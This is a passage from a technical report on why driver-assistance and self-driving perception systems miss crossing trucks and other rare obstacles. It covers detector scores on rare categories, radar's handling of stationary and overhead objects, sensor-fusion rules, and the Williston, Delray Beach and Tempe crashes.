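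The report includes no data from the car to confirm that Autopilot was on, and no official finding on why the car did not slow down earlier. Jalopnik offered two explanations familiar from the Williston crash: cameras have trouble distinguishing a pale object on a bright day, and designers are reluctant to let radar echoes from stationary objects trigger the brakes. Either could explain the crash even if the unfamiliar view of the truck played no part. The case shows that a car can meet a truck in such a position, but not how much the position mattered.

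### Rare categories

Two papers from 2026 show how strongly detection scores depend on the number of training examples. Both use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar, and divide its 18 categories into common, medium and rare. Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *SemLT3D*, tested detectors that rely on cameras alone. *FOMO-3D* combines cameras with lidar. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100:

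| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Camera | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D | Camera | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D, larger pretrained network | Camera | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| FOMO-3D | Camera and lidar | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |

Lidar gives CenterPoint a large advantage over StreamPETR on common objects and almost none on rare ones. The lidar may well have measured points on the rare objects, but a detector trained on few examples of them still can't turn those points into a correctly labelled box.

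Rare objects also tend to be small or easy to confuse with other objects, so rarity is not the only cause of their low scores. An experiment in *FOMO-3D* helps to separate these causes. The system's camera branch uses a detector pretrained on billions of image-text pairs from the internet. When the researchers replaced this detector with one trained on driving images, which had the usual shortage of rare objects, the score for rare objects dropped from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score for common objects stayed at about 80. The sensors and the test objects were the same, so the training data are the likely reason for the drop.

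A low score doesn't always mean the car would drive into the object. In one scene, a lidar-only detector labelled a child as an adult. The benchmark counts that as an error in the rare category "child", although the detector still found a person. Detectors do better on trailers than on the truly rare categories. On a separate set of highway recordings, FOMO-3D scored 74.2 for towed objects such as trailers and 87.2 for vehicles. But trailers on a highway mostly travel in the same direction as the car, so these scores don't show how well it would detect a trailer from the side, as at Williston.

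Failures on rare objects are also hard to measure. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a system for roadside cameras whose training data contained fewer than 200 commercial trucks and large vans combined, about 1.1% of the total. The main test set had ten commercial trucks, so a single error would change the result by ten percentage points, and the paper draws no firm conclusions about these trucks.

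### Obstacles outside the list

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA*, a test for unusual obstacles. It has 1,500 real scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 categories. Each object blocks, or is about to block, a path the car could take. The objects are either of kinds that driving datasets normally leave out or odd examples of familiar kinds. Over 90% are of the kinds normally left out, including dogs, strollers and large numbers of traffic cones and barriers.

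The best detector, RetinaNet, had an average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary driving images from the dataset it was trained on. Li and colleagues ignored labels in this comparison and accepted any box in the right place, even if the detector had called a dog a pedestrian. Recall was therefore low because the detectors had drawn no suitable box.

Average recall is the mean of results under increasingly strict requirements for how closely a box must fit its object, so RetinaNet's score does not mean that it missed 87% of the obstacles. Under the most lenient requirement, that the box and the object overlap by half, recall was 23.2% on all the objects and 58.1% on those of common categories. Li and colleagues also built most of the collection by discarding objects that another detector had already found. The result therefore shows how detectors do on selected hard cases and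 doesn't measure how often a car meets one.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The cheapest remedy is to make each rare example count for more during training. One can show it to the network repeatedly, or increase the penalty for getting it wrong. A popular version is the focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t)=-\alpha_t(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\ln p_t$$

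Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, $\alpha_t$ is a weight that can be larger for rare categories, and γ controls how far the penalty shrinks for easy examples. With γ at zero and $\alpha_t$ at one, the formula is the ordinary training penalty. An easy example with $p_t$ = 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.105 and a hard one with $p_t$ = 0.1 gets 2.30, about 22 times as much. Setting γ to 2 reduces the penalties to 0.001 and 1.87. The hard example now counts almost 1,800 times as much as the easy one, so one difficult truck can still have a substantial effect on training among thousands of easy patches of road.

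But the focal loss formula treats labelling mistakes and difficult trucks alike. When the detector gives an unlabelled truck a high score, the formula counts this as a hard example and keeps most of the penalty, while it removes nearly all of the penalty for correctly classified empty road. The focal loss can therefore train the detector more strongly to give unlabelled objects low scores.

Weighting also moves errors from one category to another. In the Bayes example, multiplying the weight of trailers by 1,000 would cancel the prior, and the network would classify the ambiguous object as a trailer with 98% confidence. On the road, 20 out of 21 such objects would still be structures, so the network would raise 20 false alarms for every trailer it detected.

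Weighting also adds no information about what rare objects look like. *FOMO-3D* cites this as the reason resampling and reweighting have had limited success, often while making results worse for common categories. The roadside-camera system used both the focal loss and extra sampling of rare vehicles, which only partly made up for the imbalance. SemLT3D tries to get the missing information from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It scored 2.8 points higher than StreamPETR, which it builds on, for rare categories and 6 points higher for medium ones, but 2.4 points lower for common ones.

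### Searching recordings for hard cases

A company with many cars on the road can search the cars' recordings for rare examples. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarizes a 2020 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, explained how his team did this for stop signs partly hidden by leaves. The engineers could tell that the software was having trouble partly because the boxes it drew around these signs flickered. They trained a small model on the examples they had and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of similar images. The team then retrained the main software on these images.

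That procedure works well for a problem somebody has noticed, but it needs a symptom, such as the flickering, and some initial examples. An object the detector never reports produces no flickering box, and a search for images resembling hidden stop signs won't return overturned trucks.

To find objects that a detector had missed, Li and colleagues used a search that doesn't require specifying the types of object in advance. They grouped the lidar points above the ground into solid objects, removed those that the camera software classified as background, and then removed those that an ordinary detector had found. On a subset of CODA collected without this method, the search found 45% of the large unusual objects at the lenient overlap requirement, compared with 8% for Faster R-CNN.

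The method's background filter discards anything that mostly overlaps with image regions labelled as background, such as buildings, walls or sky. If the camera software mistook a white trailer for sky, the filter would discard the kind of object the search was meant to find. The method also requires lidar recordings, which a camera-only car can't supply. It reduced a million scenes by about 90%, but inspectors still had to check the rest. They kept 1,057, about one in a thousand of the original scenes.

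### Making the missing examples

Simulated images can show views that are too rare or too dangerous to record. Alcorn and colleagues trained an older classifier, AlexNet, with added images of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven objects that were not in the training data. AlexNet had mostly learned those particular objects rather than how vehicles in general look from odd angles. Thirty objects is very few by today's standards, so a larger collection might do better.

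Newer methods use image generators to make the training data more varied. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaces common objects in KITTI street scenes with rare ones, and reports that detection of cyclists improved by 34.75% on average. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates matching camera and lidar data for a new object, then checks the object's appearance and shape. Lee, Lee and colleagues argue that older methods, which paste in copies of recorded objects, offer too little variety and often put the object in an implausible place. Adding their generated objects improved detection of rare categories on the nuScenes and Lyft driving datasets.

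Developers must still decide which objects to generate, and they are more likely to think of a cyclist than of a truck on its side. The realism checks may also exclude the most unusual objects. A filter that selects for resemblance to real lidar recordings could reject an accurate picture of an overturned truck if the recordings contain none. Lee and colleagues don't report such a failure, but any method that measures realism against the data it is meant to extend runs this risk.

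### A general category for obstacles

Developers can avoid listing every object by labelling anything solid on the road as "obstacle". But obstacles vary widely, and a detector trained on this label, as with an "other" category, recognises only those that resemble its training examples. The nuScenes dataset has a similar label, "debris", which according to Vo and colleagues can mean a trash container, a ladder or fallen cargo. In one of their example scenes, the detector StreamPETR missed the debris entirely.

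In CODA, Li and colleagues tested a detector's region-proposal stage by itself because that stage ignores categories. Trained on the same images as RetinaNet, it reached an average recall of 10.6%, less than RetinaNet's 12.8%. They also tested ORE, a detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown". It reached 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for Faster R-CNN, the detector it is based on. When it had to identify objects from new categories as unknown, it found only 3.4% of them. These methods are at least four years old, so newer ones may do better.

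### What more data can and cannot cover

Collecting data works best when developers know what is missing, and *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding these gaps. The designers write down the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds and conditions they are building the system for, and then compare it with the recordings. For trucks in cities, their list includes tight turns in which the trailer swings into the next lane. Existing driving datasets mostly show light vehicles, so *TruckV2X* (2025) provides camera and lidar data centred on tractors and trailers.

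A list of this kind contains only what somebody thought to write down, and it grows quickly. Twenty kinds of vehicle, seen from 12 directions, in five positions (upright, on one side and so on) and ten kinds of light, make 12,000 combinations. Suppose each turns up once in 10 million miles on average. The chance that a particular one has not appeared after *M* million miles is $e^{-M/10}$. About 4,400 combinations would still be missing after 10 million miles, and about 600 after 30 million. A network can recognize some of the missing combinations from similar examples, though the pose experiments suggest that it often can't. In practice, some combinations are much rarer than others, and the rarest would remain missing for much longer.

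A million cars could drive 30 million miles in a day. A company with that many cars would find it harder to notice an unusual object in the recordings than to record it, because nobody can watch them all and the software that sorts them may also have missed the object. Li and colleagues consider it impossible to annotate every category of object that can appear on a road. But the industry already knew before the Williston crash that crossing trailers were a gap.

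## Why automotive radar ignores overhead and stationary objects

The radar in the Williston Tesla did not need contrast between the trailer and the sky, or training on photographs of trucks. But radar of that generation had trouble distinguishing a truck across the lane from a bridge over it, and designers had good reason to keep cars from braking for bridges.

### What a radar measures

An automotive radar typically works at about 77 GHz. The delay of the echo gives the distance, or range, and is about 0.67 microseconds for an object 100 metres away. If the car and the object are getting closer, the echo also comes back at a slightly higher frequency, which is the Doppler effect. The shift is

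$$f_d = \frac{2v_r}{\lambda}$$

where $v_r$ is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. At 74 mph, or 33 m/s, a car approaching a wall would measure a shift of about 17,000 Hz. The shift depends only on radial speed, meaning how fast the range changes. Movement across the line of sight produces no shift.

The radar finds an object's direction by comparing the echo at several antennas. When the antennas are side by side, an echo from the left reaches the leftmost one first, and the tiny delay before it reaches the others gives the horizontal angle. Measuring the vertical angle requires antennas at different heights. According to *RadarXFormer* (2026), traditional automotive radars have only a horizontal row of antennas and cannot resolve elevation. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) attributes this to designers prioritizing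 the horizontal angle because cars move in a plane.

Automotive radar has coarse angular resolution even horizontally. The radar in *A Novel Approach to Vehicle Pose Estimation using Automotive Radar* (2021) could separate objects about 8 degrees apart, which is 14 metres at a distance of 100 metres. It was much better at separating objects by range (17 cm) and by radial speed (0.04 m/s).

### Why a crossing truck looks stationary

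Suppose a truck is *x* metres ahead of a car and *y* metres to the side, and is crossing towards the car's lane at right angles. The range is $R=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. The car's speed *v* reduces *x* and the truck's speed *u* reduces *y*, so the range shrinks at a rate of $(xv+yu)/R$. If θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the line to the truck, this becomes

$$v_r = v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta$$

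For a stationary object, *u* is zero and only the first term remains. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this cosine rule to sort radar points into static and moving ones. But when the crossing truck is straight ahead, θ is zero, so the second term vanishes even though the truck is moving. At 74 mph, the range closes at 33 m/s, as it would for a bridge.

The truck's own motion slightly changes the speed that the radar measures for parts of the truck just to the side of the car's path. If the truck crosses at 7 m/s (16 mph), the change is 0.2 m/s for a part 100 metres away and 3 metres to the side. *SAFERad* (2025), which deals with driving at low speeds, gives the speed resolution of most automotive radars as about 0.25 m/s and calls for an extra margin because the car's measurement of its own speed is imperfect. The 2021 pose-estimation paper treated a target as stationary if its measured speed was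 within 0.5 m/s of $v\cos\theta$. By that test, only the parts of the truck more than about 7 metres to the side would count as moving. The truck at Williston was almost 22 metres long, so one end or the other could have counted as moving while the part in the car's lane counted as stationary.

The truck at Williston may not have crossed the highway at a right angle, because the NTSB recorded that the side road meets the highway at 109 degrees. A truck lined up with that road would have been moving along the highway at about a third of its own speed, or 2.3 m/s if it was travelling at 7 m/s. A radar can measure a speed difference of that size. Nobody has published the speed threshold in Tesla's software, and the truck's engine controller no longer held the data from the crash, so it is uncertain whether the software would have classified the truck as moving.

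The angle could also have weakened the echo. Tesla wrote in a September 2016 post that to radar "anything metallic looks like a mirror", as reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*. A flat metal panel facing the car squarely returns a strong echo, but one turned by 19 degrees deflects most of the waves to the side, leaving the wheels, frame and edges to return an echo. This would fit the theory that the radar never detected the truck, which Tesla's engineers were reportedly still considering in July 2016. It is only a possibility, since no radar data from the approach are public.

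A truck that appears stationary is also harder to separate from its surroundings. Radars distinguish objects that are close together partly by their speeds. If a roadside sign is at the same range as the truck and only a few degrees away, the two have nearly the same closing speed and can merge into one echo.

### Telling a trailer from a sign by height

Demler, the analyst who doubted Musk's explanation, argued that an overhead sign hangs too high for a radar to confuse it with a trailer. Although the difference in height is large in metres, it is a small angle when measured from the radar. Suppose the radar is 0.5 metres above a level road, the trailer's side extends from 1.1 to 4.1 metres above the road, and the sign's underside is at 5.2 metres (17 feet). The vertical angle from the radar to a point at height *h* and horizontal distance *R* is $\arctan((h-0.5)/R)$.

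| Distance | Trailer side | Underside of sign | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.7° to 4.1° | 5.4° | 1.3° |
| 100 m | 0.3° to 2.1° | 2.7° | 0.6° |
| 200 m | 0.2° to 1.0° | 1.3° | 0.3° |

The gap widens as the car gets closer, but the software has to decide whether to brake while the car is still far away. At 33 m/s, a car needs 68 metres to stop under hard braking of 8 m/s². A sign eventually leaves the top of the radar beam as the car approaches, while a trailer stays in it. But if the beam reaches 5 degrees above the horizontal, the underside of the sign doesn't leave it until the car is 54 metres away, which is too close to stop from that speed.

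These angles also assume a flat road. If the road tips downwards by 2.15% just in front of the car, a sign 100 metres away is 2.15 metres lower relative to the car's direction of travel. Its underside then appears at 1.5 degrees, within the range that the trailer occupied on the level road. If the road tips upwards by the same amount, the trailer spans 1.6 to 3.3 degrees, which includes the sign's usual 2.7. Both shifts are about 1.2 degrees, twice the gap between the trailer and the sign at that distance. Accelerating or braking can also shift the angles by changing the car's pitch, as Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) point out in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*.

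This calculation uses an illustrative radar height and trailer dimensions, and does not reconstruct the crash. The 2.15% is the grade of US-27A at Williston, but the descent started 1,132 feet before the intersection and continued 327 feet past it. The car and the trailer were therefore on roughly the same slope for the last ten seconds, so the grade would have changed the angle very little.

### Why designers discarded stationary echoes

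A motorway is full of metal that is not in the way, such as guard rails, lamp posts, manhole covers and bridges. All of it approaches the radar at $v\cos\theta$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $\theta$ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the object. Vehicles moving along the road approach at other speeds, so a designer can remove most of the clutter and keep the traffic by discarding every echo that fits this formula. That was reasonable for adaptive cruise control, which brought radar into cars on a large scale in the 1990s and mainly had to follow moving vehicles. But the same rule discards a stopped car, a fallen load, and the part of a crossing truck that is directly ahead. The Williston Tesla cannot have applied it to every echo, because Tesla designed the braking to respond to stopped vehicles in the lane.

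Some overhead structures still get through such filters. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a search by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, for cases in which automatic emergency braking activated wrongly and the driver did not intervene. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten events. The sample is small, but it shows that the designers' concern was realistic. Such phantom braking at motorway speed can also cause a rear-end collision.

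### Tesla's whitelist of harmless objects

Tesla announced a different approach in a September 2016 post. It wanted the radar to trigger the brakes without camera confirmation, so it needed another way to rule out signs and bridges.

Software version 8.0 gave the car access to six times as many radar objects as before, using the same hardware. The radar took a snapshot every tenth of a second, and a car at 74 mph travels 3.3 metres in that time. The software could compare successive snapshots with the car's speed and expected path to discard false reflections and estimate whether a real object was on a collision course.

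Height was still a problem, and Tesla gave two examples: an overhead sign on a rise in the road and a bridge where the road dips underneath. Both can look like a collision ahead, and neither the navigation data nor the GPS height was accurate enough to show whether the car would pass underneath. By the time the road's pitch changed, Tesla wrote, it would be too late to brake.

Tesla planned to use its customers' cars to identify harmless objects. At first, the cars would only record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects that the radar detected. The software would calculate in the background when it would have braked, compare this with what the driver did, and upload the result. Once several cars had driven safely past an object, with or without Autopilot, Tesla would add it to a whitelist of harmless objects sorted by location.

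Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the car would start to brake mildly on radar evidence alone. The braking force would increase with the system's confidence that a collision was coming, reaching full strength at about 99.99%.

The whitelist records what earlier cars passed safely at each location, and the system uses this record in place of a height measurement. This suits a truck crossing in the open, because no earlier car would have passed a trailer standing there. According to Just Auto, Musk told reporters that the new version "would see a large metal object across the road" and would probably have braked at Williston. His claim applied to the finished scheme, because the first release could not have braked by radar alone. The cars would initially only gather data, according to Morris (2016) in *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*.

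The scheme is weaker at locations already on the whitelist. If a truck has stopped under a whitelisted bridge, its echo has the same position and closing speed as the bridge's, and a radar that can't measure height can't directly tell that the truck is lower. If the software ignores everything at that location, it also ignores the truck. It could check whether the echo is stronger or has a different shape than on earlier passes, but Tesla's post does not mention such a check. GPS positions can also be several metres off, so the ignored area has to extend beyond the bridge and could cover a truck just in front of it.

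A safe pass also shows only that the object was out of the way that day. Several cars might pass a lorry parked on the shoulder and put it on the whitelist. If another lorry later breaks down there with its trailer sticking out into the lane, the old entry could suppress the warning. On roads that few Teslas use, an unnecessary warning is more likely, because a new sign gantry has no entry yet.

The gradual braking limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also limits the benefit when the obstacle is real. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² over the last 50 metres slows only from 33 to 28 m/s before impact, whereas at 8 m/s² it would slow to 17 m/s. Tesla's promise of a dramatically lower impact speed therefore depends on the software detecting the obstacle with near certainty early enough to brake hard.

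*Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar* (Fowler, 2016) reports that Musk called the problem very hard and said Tesla had solved it through software. The announcement included no measured rates of missed obstacles or false braking. A similar underride crash happened at Delray Beach in 2019, more than two years later, so the upgrade did not end such crashes, though Tesla may not have extended radar-only braking to that car.

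### Tesla without radar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its production cars have no lidar, according to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Musk argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data may conflict with the cameras'. A car without radar can't brake for a radar echo from a bridge, but it also has no second sensor to detect a truck that the cameras miss.

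The cameras still have trouble with low contrast. In October 2026, Musk explained why Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, closes at 11 pm, writing that the main problem was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, replies that lidar and radar handle such scenes. The argument is strong for lidar, which supplies its own light and measures shape. It is weaker for radar, because a kitten returns little energy and, when sitting still, has the same closing speed as the road around it. Adding sensors doesn't guarantee safety either. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, uses 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation cars, but DonanımHaber notes that a cat has ended up under a Waymo car too.

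### Radars that measure height

Engineers had a partial remedy for the height problem before Williston. Some of the radar's waves travel straight to an object and back, while others bounce off the road on the way. For a radar at height $h_r$ and an object at height $h_t$, the bounce makes a one-way path longer by about

$$\Delta = \frac{2h_r h_t}{R}$$

The direct and bounced waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on this difference, so the echo rises and falls in strength as the car approaches. It does this faster for higher objects. For a 77 GHz radar mounted 0.5 metres above the road, the echo from a sign 5.2 metres above the road goes through about 1.5 cycles as the car moves from 100 to 90 metres away. The echo from an object 1.1 metres above the road goes through only 0.3 cycles over the same distance.

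*Radar-interference-based bridge identification for collision avoidance systems* (2011) used this pattern to tell bridges from stationary obstacles. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) found the pattern suitable for estimating height, but tested it with a small metal reflector no more than 2.5 metres above the ground. A trailer reflects from many heights at once, which would blur the pattern. The car also has to travel some distance before the pattern becomes clear.

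Newer radars, called 4D or imaging radars, add antennas at different heights so that they can measure vertical angle as well as range, horizontal angle and radial speed. Their vertical resolution is still limited. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) uses K-Radar, a collection of 4D radar recordings that divides 30 degrees of elevation into 37 steps of about 0.8 degrees. At 100 metres, the trailer and the sign in the example above are less than one step apart vertically.

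Software may also discard the height information. That paper keeps only the strongest echo at each combination of range, horizontal angle and speed, whatever its height, and describes this as standard practice for 4D radar. This is a sensible way to reduce the data when most traffic occupies a narrow band of heights, but it merges a bridge and a truck stopped beneath it into a single value. The extra antennas should prevent that confusion.

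The most direct measurements of how well radar separates the two come from Bosch, which also supplied Tesla's radar. Tatarchenko and Rambach (2023), in *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar*, trained a small neural network to sort radar objects into five categories. One of them, "underridable", covers things a car can pass beneath, such as bridges and street lights. Another, "overridable", covers things it can drive over, such as manhole covers and drink cans. The data came from test tracks and from real drives in cities, on rural roads and on highways. These are the shares that the network classified correctly:

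| Input | Cars | Underridable | Overridable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar points only | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| Radar points and raw spectra | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Each result is for one object in a single measurement cycle, so a system that combines many cycles could do better if the errors don't persist from one cycle to the next. The table doesn't show how many of the misclassified cars the network labeled as bridges, a far more dangerous error than labeling them as cyclists. Trucks were not a category, and Tatarchenko and Rambach report no separate results for crossing vehicles.

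In one of their examples, a single bad measurement led the network to classify a manhole cover as an overhead object. When the researchers deleted the highest elevation value among the cover's radar points, the network classified it correctly. They note that angle measurements are noisier when the echo is weak. Echoes from distant objects are often weak, and a fast car has to classify objects while they are still far away.

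Crossing vehicles are also scarce in radar data. *RadarOSV* (2026), which describes a system that reconstructs the shapes and motion of objects from radar, reports that most objects in its data travel along the road and few cross it. In one example scene, the system predicted a large vehicle where there was only a static roadside structure.

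## Combining sensors and tracking objects over time

A camera and a radar often give conflicting data about whether something is in the car's way, so the software needs a rule for combining the data, a process called sensor fusion. The software must also track each object over time, because a single position doesn't show where the object is going. A car can miss an obstacle at either step even after a sensor has detected it.

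### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

As a hypothetical example, suppose a camera detects 90% of obstacles and a radar detects 80%. On a clear road, the camera reports a false obstacle in 1% of cases and the radar in 2%. Suppose also that the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. If the system requires both sensors to detect an obstacle, it detects the obstacle with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it requires only one, the probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

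| Rule | Obstacles detected | False alarms on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 80% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 72% | 0.02% |
| Either is enough | 98% | 2.98% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses 28% of obstacles, nearly three times as many as with the camera alone. Accepting a detection from either sensor reduces the misses to 2% but produces about 150 times as many false alarms as requiring agreement.

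The 98% combined detection rate depends heavily on the two sensors' misses being independent. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard for both sensors. The camera detects 9% of the hard obstacles and 99% of the others, while the radar detects 8% and 88%. Overall, the camera still detects 90% of obstacles and the radar 80%.

| Obstacles | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (nine in ten) | 87.1% | 99.9% |
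| Hard (one in ten) | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| All | 78.5% | 91.5% |

The car now misses 8.5% of obstacles under the looser rule, over four times the 2% that the independent calculation predicted. Almost all of these misses are hard obstacles. In general, if the detection probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and *c* is the covariance, a measure of how far the two detections occur together, then

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + c, \qquad P(\text{either}) = p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2 - c$$

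In this example *c* is 0.065. A developer who tested each sensor separately would measure 90% and 80% whether or not *c* was zero, so measuring *c* requires testing both sensors together on the same obstacles.

A crossing trailer can be hard for both a camera and a radar to recognize, for physically unrelated reasons. It can be hard for the camera because it is pale, and for the radar because the car approaches it at the same speed as it would a bridge. The sensors can also share a design gap, as in the Williston crash, where Tesla had designed both for rear-end collisions.

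Repeated measurements have the same weakness. A white panel against a white sky looks much the same in every frame, so a camera that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the misses were independent and occurred in 10% of frames, the camera would miss the panel ten times in a row only once in ten billion cases.

### Probabilistic and learned fusion

Fusion software doesn't have to treat each sensor's report as a vote. It can estimate the probability of an obstacle by multiplying the odds by a ratio for each sensor:

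$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r_{\text{camera}} \times r_{\text{radar}}$$

Each ratio compares how often a report occurs when an obstacle is present with how often it occurs when the road is clear. With the invented figures, a camera detection has a ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and a radar detection has a ratio of 40. Silence also counts as evidence, with ratios of about 0.10 for the camera and 0.20 for the radar. The result depends on how common obstacles are at that place:

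| Reports | Obstacle in 1 of 1,000 cases | Obstacle in 1 of 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 78% | 99% |
| Camera only | 1.8% | 27% |
| Radar only | 0.4% | 8% |
| Neither detects | 0.002% | 0.04% |

An object detected only by the camera might justify gentle braking at a busy junction but no response on an empty motorway. The software can also score evidence by its strength, so a weak radar echo still contributes to the decision.

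Here too, multiplying the ratios assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. In the example, the formula reduces the odds of an obstacle by a factor of nearly 50 when neither sensor detects one. For a hard obstacle, which both sensors usually miss, the odds should fall by only about 14%. With this formula, the car therefore calculates that the road is very likely clear even when the lack of detections is almost no evidence that it is.

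Learned fusion replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from examples how to combine data from several sensors. It could learn, for instance, to rely less on the camera at night. It can also combine signals that are too weak for any one sensor's detector to report. But it needs examples of situations in which the sensors fail, and crossing trailers may be as rare in its training data as in a camera detector's training data.

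FOMO-3D, the 2026 detector that adds a camera to lidar, scored far higher on rare objects than the lidar-only CenterPoint. More than half of that advantage depended on what the camera network had learned in pretraining, so the gain didn't come from the second sensor alone.

Musk argued against lidar and radar in 2025 by asking which sensor wins if they disagree with the cameras, Futurism reported. The first table partly supports his objection, since adding a second sensor makes one kind of error more common under either simple rule. But probabilistic fusion doesn't require choosing one sensor in every disagreement.

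Waymo takes the opposite position. Its vice president of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, considers lidar and radar important to safety, according to *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025). In August 2026, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov described the sensor types as complementary, "not backups to each other" (*Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Slashdot). He conceded that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance, but argued that safety then stops improving too early. Both companies are defending designs they have already chosen, and these statements are arguments rather than measurements.

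### Tesla's agreement rule and the Delray Beach crash

According to NHTSA, the 2015 Tesla's AEB used the stricter rule and braked only when the radar and camera agreed. At Williston, a miss by the camera was therefore enough to prevent braking, whatever the radar measured.

In September 2016, Tesla planned to let the radar trigger the brakes by itself, which was a move towards the looser rule. But a 2018 Model 3 that crashed in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 still had an AEB system that required both sensors to agree.

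The car was travelling south on US 441 at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The driver had switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and the automatic steering 2.4 seconds after that. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked, and the collision warning did not sound. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed him.

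The crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, four minutes before civil twilight began, so a bright sky can't explain this miss. The trailer had side marker lights and reflective tape along its lower edge.

Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to handle crossing traffic or prevent high-speed crashes. It added that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that the camera and radar never matched on an object. This account suggests that the vision system detected the truck at least intermittently, but it does not show whether the radar ever did.

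Two correct detections can also fail to match. Fusion software usually pairs a camera object with a radar object if their estimated positions and speeds are close enough. If the camera software mistakes the bottom edge of a trailer for its point of contact with the road, it can estimate the trailer's distance as 200 metres when it is really 50. If the radar measures 50 metres, the fusion software may treat the two reports as different objects, each detected by only one sensor. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree would not brake for either. Nobody has published data that would show whether this happened at Delray Beach.

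The software had little time to resolve such a conflict. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, so if the truck was moving at a steady 11 mph, its front would have reached the car's path about 2.7 seconds before impact. The car was then about 83 metres away and needed about 60 metres to stop under hard braking of 8 m/s². The software therefore had roughly three quarters of a second to decide to brake in time to stop, unless it had already predicted from the truck's motion that the truck would enter the lane. Braking later could still have reduced the impact speed, or delayed the car enough for more of the trailer to pass.

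### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The failure was in the software that classified her, predicted her path and decided whether to brake.

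The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its category. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

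NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
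| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

When the lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software lost her tracking history for the first time because it treated her as a new object instead of continuing the track that the radar had started. After that, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along a lane, never that she would walk across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. Away from a crosswalk, even that label would not have given her an explicit crossing goal, but the software could have inferred one from her speed if the label had persisted.

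At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

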